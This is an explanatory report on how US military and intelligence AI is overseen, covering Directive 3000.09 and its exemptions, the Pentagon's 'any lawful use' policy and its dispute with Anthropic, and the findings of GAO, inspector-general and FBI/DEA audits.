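- similar weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

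The ship-mounted Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, is the sort of weapon that the exemption for defending crewed ships describes.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance or anything that is not a weapon system. The exclusion for cyber capabilities is the most important for AI. Software that chose and attacked a computer network on its own would not need senior review or have to follow the directive's rule on human judgment. The 2024 framework's safeguards covered some software of this kind, but Trump rescinded the framework, and no public rule appears to cover such software now.

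Program officials normally decide whether an exemption applies. The directive calls for purchasing rules that make them document the decision before development and again before fielding. A working group from several offices, including DOT&E and CDAO, can advise a program on whether it needs the review, but only at the program's request. As with the definition of a national security system, the people who know the technology best would also benefit from a looser interpretation.

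### How often the review has happened

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, which had existed for more than six years. The public cannot tell whether the Pentagon had not tried to develop any weapon that would need the review, or whether an exemption had covered every such weapon.

Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of unanswered questions about which weapons had gone through the review process. In August 2023, a senior official said the process had started but the details were "not unclassified". The next month, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon, and gave no reason.

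The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. A waiver is easy to defend once a war has begun, and the directive's other requirements, such as testing and legal review, still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not define urgency.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to give it more information than the public gets. Under a 2023 law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. A 2024 law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* added notice of waivers and extended the yearly report to cover legal reviews. These requirements matter most for waivers,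 because people outside the Pentagon would otherwise have little evidence that a program had skipped the review.

### The overdue revision

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the defense secretary until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The 2012 and 2023 versions were both public, so the Pentagon has probably missed the deadline, though it could have issued a restricted version. If it did, the defense committees should know under the 30-day rule. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to current policy.

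In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona argued that the order's 90-day deadline, combined with its instruction to remove barriers to rapid deployment, raised doubts about whether officials would analyze the risks (Gallego 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to turn allies against hosting US forces. About a week later he told NOTUS that he had not received a reply. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

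A revision does not necessarily change much. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version grew from 15 pages to 24 and added the working group and a flowchart, but imposed no major new limits. The definitions may matter most this time. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is as a critical gap, and favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

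### A target-proposing tool goes through the checks

Suppose an Army command wants a tool that scans drone video and satellite images, marks likely enemy vehicles, ranks them and suggests a weapon to use against each. An officer accepts or rejects every suggestion. The tool cannot fire anything, and it runs on a classified network.

The tool is a national security system, so OMB's ordinary AI rules do not apply. Under the 2020 principles, which do apply, its developers should define what it is for, keep records that an auditor could follow and make sure staff can turn it off. A security official has to authorize it before it goes onto the network. Its program office should test it, but DOT&E will take part only if it has chosen to oversee the program.

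Most checks on weapons do not apply to an AI tool that picks targets for an officer to strike. The missile may have passed a legal review years ago, but the tool probably needs no such review. A military lawyer may still advise on the strike. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so its rules on realistic testing and clear controls do not apply to the tool either.

| Check | Does it apply to the tool? | What the public can see |
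|---|---|---|
| OMB's practices for high-impact AI | No, because the tool is a national security system | Nothing about the tool |
| 2020 ethical principles | Yes | The principles, but no assessment of the tool |
| Legal review of weapons | Probably not, because the tool is not a weapon | Nothing |
| Security authorization | Yes | Nothing |
| Developmental testing | Yes, under the program's own plan | Usually nothing |
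| Operational testing under DOT&E | Only if DOT&E oversees the program | Possibly a summary in DOT&E's annual report |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, because the tool is not a weapon system | The directive's text |
| Senior review | No | Nothing about particular weapons |

If the Army built the same software into a tank's gunsight, the tank would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive's definition includes weapons that cue and rank targets for an operator. The directive's rules on testing, legal review and controls would apply, but the tank would not need senior review. If the software could also fire without an operator choosing the target, the tank would need senior review too. The requirements would change with the design, even though the algorithm could make the same mistakes in every version.

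The standalone tool can still contribute to a deadly error. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It does not report that AI chose the target. Checks on the missile would not catch this kind of mistake, because a missile can work perfectly and still hit the wrong building.

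An officer's approval is supposed to catch the AI's errors. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so officers may have had longer than that to decide on each attack. Still, critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

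CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would bring the tool under the directive, but it could also draw in maps, intelligence databases and message systems, and senior officials could not review all of those. A more modest solution within the existing categories would be to treat target-proposing software as the Pentagon treats the gunsight. Program offices would then have to meet the directive's testing and design rules but would not need approval from three senior officials.

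### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. It requires the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. AI companies usually publish usage policies, which list prohibited uses of their models. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It also made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models.

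In 2020 the Pentagon used "responsible" to describe how its own staff should behave. Hegseth's strategy uses the word for something that suppliers may not restrict. The five principles do not depend on suppliers, so the strategy can keep them and still remove a limit that came from outside the department.

According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can also revise or waive Directive 3000.09, which is a department policy. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" therefore agrees in advance to uses that the Pentagon's rules may currently forbid but could later permit.

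### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes how the dispute reached the courts.

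Anthropic won one case in August 2026, when a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. It lost the other on 25 September, when a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, and no later decision appears to be public.

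The rulings are less contradictory than they look, because a government can have a real security concern about a supplier and also punish it for what it has said in public. The California court examined the punishment, and the appeals court's majority examined the security risk.

Meanwhile, the White House had issued a memo, NSPM-11, to prevent another such conflict. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, interprets it as offering closer collaboration to companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

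### Can a supplier's contract serve as oversight?

The government has a strong objection to letting an AI supplier limit how the military uses its model. Voters choose the president, and Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, but AI companies are not elected. If each supplier added its own limits, a commander might have to remember which model allowed which operation. A company could also change its policy because of a new owner or a public campaign. In the worst case, a supplier would cut off or alter a model during a battle, and soldiers would bear the consequences.

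This last danger comes more from the supplier's technical control than from the contract. The Pentagon could run a copy of the model on its own computers, where the company could neither switch it off nor change it. If the Pentagon then broke a promise not to use that copy for mass surveillance, the company would be left with ordinary remedies, such as suing or declining to renew the contract. The government could still object that a private company should not set military policy, but it would have less reason to call the company a security risk.

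Contract terms have some advantages as a check. They can apply on classified networks, where the public can see almost nothing. The supplier is also outside the chain of command and often knows better than its customer where a model fails. Anthropic's refusal brought the question of how the Pentagon might use commercial AI into open court, which none of the internal checks had done.

Contract limits on the Pentagon's use of AI are hard to enforce because a company usually cannot see what analysts do with its model on a classified network. The company would depend on the Pentagon to report its own violations. The surveillance court depended on the NSA in the same way, but it had a judge's powers and regular reports, which a company would not have. People whom the government had wrongly watched or attacked would have no rights under the contract and might never know it existed.

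Competition weakens the terms further, because a customer that dislikes one supplier's limits can turn to another. A limit in a statute would apply to whichever model the Pentagon bought. It would also answer the government's main objection, because elected officials would have written it. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" with a law keeping human beings central to decisions on the use of force.

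## What have GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general found about military AI?

The Pentagon's internal checks on AI produce few public records, so much of the outside evidence about them comes from GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general (IG). GAO has published at least six reports since 2022 that are wholly or partly about military AI. The IG has published an evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office and finished two others that are classified. It has also taken part in a joint evaluation at the NSA. The public reports describe missing plans, unclear responsibilities and unfilled jobs. They contain very little on how often any military AI tool makes mistakes, or whether those mistakes have hurt anyone.

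### A list of what the Pentagon has

Auditors need to know which systems exist before they can choose which to examine. In 2020 a House committee asked GAO to assess the Pentagon's resources, capabilities and plans for AI. GAO reviewed the department's strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed the whole department. In March 2022 it reported that the Pentagon had started an inventory of its AI but had left out classified activities and had no overall plan for completing the list. The classified activities probably include much of the AI that the national security exemption covers.

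The Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the costs or risks of adopting AI. The department also had not settled which of its many organizations were responsible for what. GAO made seven recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them.

GAO has since closed six of the seven recommendations as implemented. It closed the recommendation on performance measures because a 2023 strategy promised that the department would establish indicators and later guidance described a process for doing so. It closed the one on common vocabulary after a September 2023 memo on terminology, although GAO's own review of the AI workforce found that the Pentagon's plans still used inconsistent terms. It closed the one on a roadmap for the inventory after the Pentagon sent OMB a high-level plan with completion dates.

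These decisions were reasonable, because the recommendations mostly asked for documents and the Pentagon produced them. But closing a recommendation doesn't mean the Pentagon knows what AI it has. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that officials gave GAO a figure of 378 uses in February 2026, but were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher.

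The Pentagon does not have to publish an AI inventory, which also affects GAO's work. For a study of AI purchases, GAO found most of its civilian examples in agencies' public inventories and news reports. To find military examples, it had to go through Pentagon officials and review a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. GAO still applied its own criteria, but nobody outside the department can check whether that list is complete. In a review of generative AI at 12 agencies, GAO could analyze the inventories of only 11, because the Pentagon did not have to file one.

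### Buying AI before deciding what it should do

In June 2023 GAO reported on how the Pentagon buys AI. Many parts of the department were already acquiring, developing or using it, but the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying it and no timeline for writing any, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either. GAO recommended more thorough planning and warned that this "fragmented approach" risked waste and inefficiency, Inside Defense reported.

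Three years later GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) showed what buying without guidance had meant in practice. GAO examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA). It read 44 contracts and other agreements, signed between 2018 and early 2025, and interviewed the officials who managed them. Four of the purchases were military:

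- Maven, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses to find possible targets in imagery for people to assess. The NGA analyzes satellite images and maps for the military and the intelligence agencies.
- Cyclops, which helps the crew of the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets.
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI and to buy services for testing it.
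- NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot for staff across the department.

NGA officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new tools as quickly as possible. They later learned that without such requirements in the contracts, they could not hold suppliers accountable for their weekly deliveries. They are now adding performance requirements and measurements before awarding follow-on contracts.

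Maven's record is useful evidence on the argument that the military needs exemptions to move fast. Maven did move fast, and it has lasted, but the missing requirements made it harder to manage. The officials in charge now think they need the kind of written standard they skipped for speed. As a cheaper precaution, they also awarded small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before committing to a larger purchase. GAO presented Maven partly as an example that other agencies could learn from.

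GAO's lessons from the other military projects were mostly about cost. The Army rejected one proposal for the XM-30 that would have cost about $300,000 a year per vehicle for AI licenses, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Linchpin officials said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

GAO also noted that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave four leading AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each, using a type of agreement that most federal purchasing rules do not cover. These agreements attract companies that don't normally work for the government, but GAO had found earlier that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. That risk matters more for exempt AI because the contract may be one of the few records an auditor can examine.

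Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI, both before and after buying it. Staff at NIST, the government's standards agency, told GAO that well-defined tests suitable for all AI do not exist yet. GAO made no recommendation on testing, but asked the Pentagon and the three civilian agencies to require their staff to record the lessons of AI purchases and share them through a GSA website. Pentagon officials said they had not done this because no policy required it, and the department agreed to change that.

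The recommendation is modest compared with what officials had told GAO about Maven. It could still help if the lessons include contract terms that let the government reject a model that performs badly. In its 2022 plan for responsible AI, the Pentagon had already ordered a toolkit with standard clauses on testing and monitoring. The toolkit was reportedly still in development in September 2025, more than three years later.

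### The people who are supposed to do the work

The Pentagon needs people who understand AI to apply rules for it, but GAO found in December 2023 that it couldn't identify its AI workforce. The department normally defines a workforce and then marks the relevant jobs in its personnel databases so that it can count them and plan hiring. For AI, it had described the types of work involved and picked out some occupations, such as computer scientists, but had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps or set a deadline.

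GAO recommended that the department assign that responsibility, set a timeline, and bring its personnel plan into line with its other AI plans. The Pentagon partly agreed and suggested changes to the wording. In its August 2024 plan, it promised to mark the jobs by September 2026 and finish the work on responsibilities by March 2027, and said it needed more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025. It counted the recommendation on the personnel plan as partly addressed and the other two as open.

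GAO's October 2026 audit of the Pentagon's responsible-AI program also found a staff shortage, which was worst in the office that runs the program. That office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, adds that the ten were supposed to include an AI ethicist. Officials in the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while they restructured after the CDAO's 2025 move. Andrew Mapes argues that the move helped the CDAO work faster, but this does not seem to apply to its responsible-AI office.

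The Responsible AI Working Council, the program's main forum, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risks. Four parts of the department told GAO that working together would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. Air Force officials, for example, were setting up their own system of governance and struggled to find out how others had done it. The council has met again since, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO concluded that it could lapse again.

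### Ten uses of AI

The same audit contains the closest public look at whether military AI projects follow the Pentagon's principles. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, two intelligence agencies, the Special Operations and Cyber Commands, and the agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO updated its summaries of the cases through March 2026. EconoTimes reports these results:

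| Question about the selected use | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the responsible-AI priorities? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone monitor its output continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Does guidance set up a body to oversee it? | Nine had done this or begun to |
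| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

Nine of the ten organizations had at least begun to set up an oversight body, but four had no requirement for their project that reflected the principles such a body would presumably apply. It is also worrying that four of the military AI projects reported no operational risks. It is hard to believe there were none, so more likely their offices had not looked for them or the projects were at too early a stage.

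Some obstacles came from secrecy or from suppliers. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified systems, where outsiders can see least. The Air Force said it could not get enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models, which staff should be able to audit under one of the Pentagon's principles. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) summarized the audit for NPR as evidence that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

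GAO warned that ten cases out of at least 378 cannot show how common these gaps are. The answers also came from the organizations responsible for the projects, and the NSA's inspector general missed the alert list after relying on the same kind of information. Here, though, the bias should make the results look better than they are, because an office has little reason to claim that it failed to identify risks.

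GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, and both recommendations remain open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's older recommendations on cooperation and the AI workforce, which is about the strongest step GAO can take.

### The inspector general's study of the AI office

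Early in 2024 the Pentagon's IG began evaluating the CDAO on its own initiative. It planned to examine the office's strategy and policy, and how well it bought AI and got the department to use it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* (2024). The IG's report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), covers only strategy and policy, although its full title still refers to acquisition. The IG explained that it had found basic documents missing and decided to concentrate on those. It said it would consider a later evaluation of how the office buys and develops AI.

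The evaluators interviewed officials in four Pentagon offices and read memos, drafts and meeting records. In 2022 the deputy defense secretary had ordered a charter for the new office by 1 June that year. Two years after the deadline, the charter, its accompanying policy and the plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy were all still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination the documents required and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policies.

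The delay had some practical effects. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer disagreed about which of them was responsible for "digital infrastructure" because neither the term nor their roles had been clearly defined. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged to form the CDAO, and the draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. The IG concluded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI.

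This conclusion concerns benefits, not safety, and the CDAO contested part of it. Its acting deputy chief for policy neither agreed nor disagreed with the IG's two recommendations. He argued that the lack of a formal plan could not be the problem, because the office had written guidance for carrying out the strategy and was already following it. He asked the IG to blame the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead, but the IG refused because it had no evidence for that explanation. The official conceded that the Pentagon might not be using AI as well as it could.

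The IG recommended finishing the plan for the strategy. The CDAO submitted its final guidance before the report came out, and the IG closed that recommendation. The IG also recommended clearing up the old documents and issuing the charter and the accompanying policy. An IG official told Federal News Network that the evaluators were checking regularly with the CDAO and would close this recommendation as soon as the office finished.

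The Pentagon issued the charter in November 2024, the same month as the IG's report. Nine months later it moved the CDAO, and the charter needed rewriting. GAO's one remaining recommendation from 2022, on who does what when parts of the department work together on AI, depends on the same revision and a related directive. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish by April 2027, almost five years after the deputy secretary's original deadline for a charter. Both watchdogs had asked the Pentagon to define who was in charge of what, but reorganization and slower-than-expected coordination delayed the work.

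### Two evaluations that the public can't read

The IG's classified evaluations seem to deal more directly with AI that people are using. In August 2023 the IG completed one on how the Pentagon's intelligence agencies use human language technology, meaning software for tasks such as transcribing, translating and searching speech and text. Little about it is public beyond the title and date.

On 9 September 2024 the IGs of the Pentagon and the NGA announced a joint evaluation of Maven, which the NGA began operating in 2022. DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration* reports that the Pentagon's IG had started the evaluation itself, based on its assessment of risks in the department. The IGs wanted to know how effectively the NGA had made Maven part of its work on imagery and "fielded the technology to DoD mission areas", according to the memo that MeriTalk quotes.

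They finished on 10 February 2026, seventeen months later. The public listing for the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows a single recommendation, which is still open and marked as not "significant". Its text is classified. The IGs may have found little wrong with Maven, or they may have examined only its integration, which could have gone well even if its models made frequent mistakes. An outsider cannot tell which is true.

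There are good reasons to classify much of such a report, since an enemy who knew which vehicles Maven tends to miss would use more of them. It is harder to see why the IGs could not publish the general subject of the recommendation, such as training, staffing or accuracy. In 2018, GAO published examples from weapons tests without naming the weapons, and Maven's existence is already public.

### What became of the recommendations

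The Pentagon accepts most of GAO's recommendations on AI but takes a long time to carry them out. The table shows the status of the main recommendations as of the latest public update.

| Report | What it asked for | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, March 2022 | Seven changes to strategies, the inventory and roles | Six implemented, one open |
| GAO, June 2023 | Planning and guidance for buying AI | Toolkit for buyers still in development in September 2025 |
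| GAO, December 2023 | Three steps to define and plan the AI workforce | Two open, one partly addressed |
| Pentagon IG, November 2024 | A plan for the AI strategy, and a charter and policy for the CDAO | Plan finished, the rest evidently open |
| Pentagon IG and NGA IG, February 2026 | One classified recommendation on Maven | Open |
| GAO, April 2026 | Recording lessons from AI purchases | Pentagon agreed |
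| GAO, October 2026 | A charter for the council, and staff for the responsible-AI office | Both open |

GAO also writes to the defense secretary every year about the recommendations it considers most important. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 28 July to Pete Hegseth, counts 1,567 open recommendations to the Pentagon, 53 of them priorities, down from 79 priorities a year earlier. According to GAO's summary of the letter, the Pentagon had carried out 17 of the 79, while GAO had removed the priority label from 16 others and added seven priorities.

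The letter, meant for the secretary's personal attention, highlights military readiness, weapons purchasing and financial management. It mentions protecting weapons from cyberattack, the subject of GAO's 2018 findings, but not AI. The 53 priorities are listed in an online database rather than in the letter, so some could concern AI. Still, GAO did not choose the Pentagon's unfinished work on AI as one of the three areas to highlight, and eleven weeks later it asked Congress to consider intervening on that work.

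According to the letter, the Pentagon had carried out 67 percent of the recommendations that GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. It has carried out six of the ten AI recommendations in GAO's reports of March 2022 and December 2023, though it has had less time to act on them.

In a memo dated 29 June, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), the Pentagon's IG announced that it would determine the status of its recommendations still open from five reports. Despite its title, the evaluation will add little to what the public knows about AI, because only one of the five, the 2024 report on the CDAO, is both public and about AI. Two others are the classified reports on language technology and Maven, and the remaining two are advisories on quantum technologies, which use the physics of very small particles for purposes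 such as sensing and computing. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

The follow-up is still worthwhile, because agencies tend to neglect recommendations once attention moves elsewhere. The IG will work at the NGA and three senior Pentagon offices, and can ask for documents that GAO's public updates don't cover. But the follow-up will check whether officials did what the IG asked, and in its only public AI evaluation the IG asked for a plan, a charter and a policy.

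### Do the audits show whether military AI works?

GAO has studied the Pentagon's AI strategies, inventory, contracts, workforce and committees, and the inspector general's one public evaluation of military AI covered strategy and policy. None of these reports appears to give an error rate for a military AI tool, compare its performance with that of people doing the same job, or count the times it contributed to a wrongful attack or a false suspicion. On safety, they mainly show that the department is badly organized to find out whether its AI is safe.

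A few audits come closer. The Maven evaluation looked at a system in use, but the inspectors general examined its integration and classified their findings. GAO's survey of ten uses covered particular projects, but GAO reported what the offices told it about their safeguards. The Pentagon's inspector general also audited Advana, a data platform run by the CDAO that collects data from 437 systems. According to MeriTalk, the audit found that the CDAO had not put in place several required controls on the connections between Advana and those systems, which created operational and security risks. The audit tested a working system and produced specific findings, but Advana stores and analyzes data and is not itself an AI tool. The controls also concern security and reliable connections more than whether anyone's conclusions are correct.

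This pattern exists partly because GAO mostly studies what Congress asks it to. Committees asked it to study the Pentagon's plans, its AI workforce and its guidance on responsible AI, and members of Congress requested the study of purchases. Timing also explains some of the pattern. When GAO reported on AI for weapons in February 2022, most of the AI intended for combat was still in development, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, so there was not much to test. That explanation is much weaker now that every combatant command uses Maven.

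The exemption probably matters too, because it leaves auditors without M-25-21's seven practices, which they could check for each tool. Four of the ten projects in GAO's survey did not have requirements that matched the Pentagon's priorities. GAO has well-developed standards for judging any agency's strategies, cooperation between offices and workforce planning, so it audits those.

The watchdogs could reply that basics such as contract requirements and monitoring come first. The officials who ran Maven learned how hard it is to demand better performance when a contract contains no requirements. An office that does not know whether anyone will monitor its AI after deployment is unlikely to notice when it starts to fail. On this view, GAO has been finding the causes of future errors, which is more useful than counting the errors afterwards.

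This is largely true, but the phone-records case shows its limits. A review of the NSA's procedures and training would probably have found most of them in order while its computer broke the court's rules every day. Even if the Pentagon finished all 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan and filled all ten jobs, auditors would still need to check how the tools perform.

GAO could do this for target-recognition software by using military testers' reports, as it did for weapons in 2018, if the testers get involved early enough and keep good records. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies did not fully follow best practices for early testing or repeated user feedback. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) lists 13 recommendations from the review.

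## What have inspectors general found in the intelligence agencies?

In December 2022, Congress ordered all the intelligence agencies' IGs to audit how their agencies were adopting AI, with a two-year deadline set by Section 6721 of the defense authorization act for 2023. Twelve IGs oversee one or more of the 18 agencies and offices in the intelligence community, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* for October 2025 to March 2026, so the order should have produced about a dozen audits.

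The law required an inspector general (IG) to assess three things: whether the agency's efforts to develop, buy and use AI for intelligence were timely and followed the ethics principles that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in 2020; how far the agency had carried out the law's other provisions on new technology; and what was getting in the way of "accelerated adoption". Congress mainly wanted to know whether the agencies were moving fast enough. An IG could assess all three without finding out whether any AI tool gives correct results.

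### The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration

The public can read at least one of these audits in full, the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It covered the FBI and the smallest member of the intelligence community, an office inside the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The auditors interviewed officials and read policies, drafts and the agencies' answers to the Director of National Intelligence's office. They tested records and procedures, not AI tools.

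FBI officials told the auditors that the whole bureau belongs to the IC. The earlier example of an FBI tool moving from intelligence staff to criminal investigators assumed that only part of it does. The officials also said that this part of the 2023 law covers only AI on the FBI's national security systems, not its ordinary police or office tools. Together, these readings could benefit the FBI, because OMB does not impose its seven practices on IC members and the narrow reading of the law limits what Congress's audit covers. But the officials also said that the FBI generally has to follow the rules for both kinds of work, and that it applies one set of policies to all its AI.

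The FBI set up an AI Ethics Council in November 2021. Once a project moves from research into planning, its team fills in a form covering the tool's purpose, benefits, risks, privacy effects and monitoring plans. The council then meets the team and can approve its tool by majority vote. A team that cannot show that its tool meets the ethical requirements must revise its plan or drop the tool. The council can therefore block a specific tool, which most of the Pentagon's checks on AI software don't allow.

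The FBI's council did not originally review AI on national security systems. The FBI ended that exemption because it expected President Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, to require such reviews, so the memorandum changed at least one agency's practice. It is unclear whether the FBI kept the change after President Trump rescinded the memorandum.

Between January 2022 and July 2024 the council approved 20 uses of AI, taking 40 days on average. During 2024 the FBI paused all but urgent reviews because OMB had issued new rules and NSM-25 was expected. By July the council had approved only one use that year, and 17 others had been waiting for an average of 173 days, one of them for 302. The FBI planned to resume normal reviews in January 2025.

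These figures partly support President Trump's claim in NSPM-11 that safeguards slow down national security AI. But a review took less than six weeks when the council was working normally, and the much longer waits came mostly from uncertainty about which rules would apply. The 2026 rescission could cause the same kind of delay, and the replacement policy is now overdue.

### What the FBI did not know about its own AI

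In 2024 the FBI was still compiling its first inventory of all its AI, including AI on national security systems. In March it asked its offices to report systems that analyze images, and in August it asked about every other kind of AI. In November it began sending detailed questions to those responsible for the systems it had found. It expected to finish in December, the month the audit came out. A separate survey of the bureau's AI needs and uses, which began in November 2023, was also unfinished. The FBI published its main AI policy only in October 2024, so the auditors could not fully judge whether its efforts matched the intelligence community's ethics principles.

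FBI staff also said that suppliers can build AI into ordinary products without telling the buyer, so an inventory might miss it. The FBI can be certain only if it gets a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and few suppliers provide one. Staff could therefore use AI without knowing it, and the Ethics Council would never see the tool. One official was also concerned that suppliers do not have to get independent tests of their AI's accuracy. The FBI partly addresses this by testing some facial recognition with NIST.

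The FBI had no research budget for trying out AI, so any trial competed with its operations for funds. The Justice Department's chief AI officer called recruiting and keeping technical staff its biggest challenge, and said the department had not used its existing legal powers to attract them. FBI staff said many people with the right skills cannot pass the background check.

The DEA's intelligence office used a single AI tool, developed and vetted by another intelligence agency, to sort and summarize foreign reporting on drugs. It otherwise worked without automation, reviewing thousands of investigative reports a month and producing about 800 intelligence products. The office had no backlog, but the auditors thought it should explore AI more actively. That was an odd thing for a watchdog to urge, although Congress had more or less asked for it.

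The audit ended with five recommendations, and both agencies agreed to theirs.

| Agency | Recommendation | Position in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DEA | Assess its intelligence office's AI needs | The office had begun work on it |
| DEA | Send Congress an overdue report on its AI | Written and awaiting the Justice Department's approval |
| FBI | Finish the survey of its AI needs and uses | Promised "as soon as practicable" |
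| FBI | Let the right officials sign flexible research agreements, or explain why not | Policy in draft |
| FBI | Send Congress an overdue report on its AI | Draft with the FBI's congressional affairs office |

The IG marked all five recommendations "resolved", which means the agency concerned has accepted the recommendation and said what it will do. The IG closes a recommendation only when it receives proof that the work is finished. None of the five involves either agency measuring a tool's accuracy or its effects on the people under investigation.

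The two reports to Congress had been due in June 2023 and were still missing in September 2024. Much of the remaining delay came from the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The auditors checked 15 provisions of the law and found that the FBI and the DEA could not complete ten of them until that office acted. The ten included a plan for recruiting AI specialists, training for the officials who buy new technology and a policy on buying commercial software. The audit did not formally evaluate the Director's office, but staff of the intelligence community's inspector general confirmed in August 2024 what the office had and had not done.

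### What the public can see of the parallel audits

The NSA's IG carried out the same audit and published a short summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2024 to March 2025. The summary sets out the law's three questions and reports in one sentence that the NSA's arrangements for governing AI were still evolving and that the auditors had found ways for it to "strengthen governance and oversight of AI capabilities". The NSA agreed with the recommendations, but the public does not know what they were. The IG lists open recommendations, the oldest from March 2011, only by date and code number, so a reader cannot match them to the AI audit.

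Less is public about the work on the Director of National Intelligence's office. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community mentions in one sentence that its earlier dealings with Congress about the Director's office's use of AI led to several new provisions in the intelligence authorization act for 2026, but it does not describe what it found. This suggests that an unpublished review can still have an effect, because Congress evidently learned enough to legislate.

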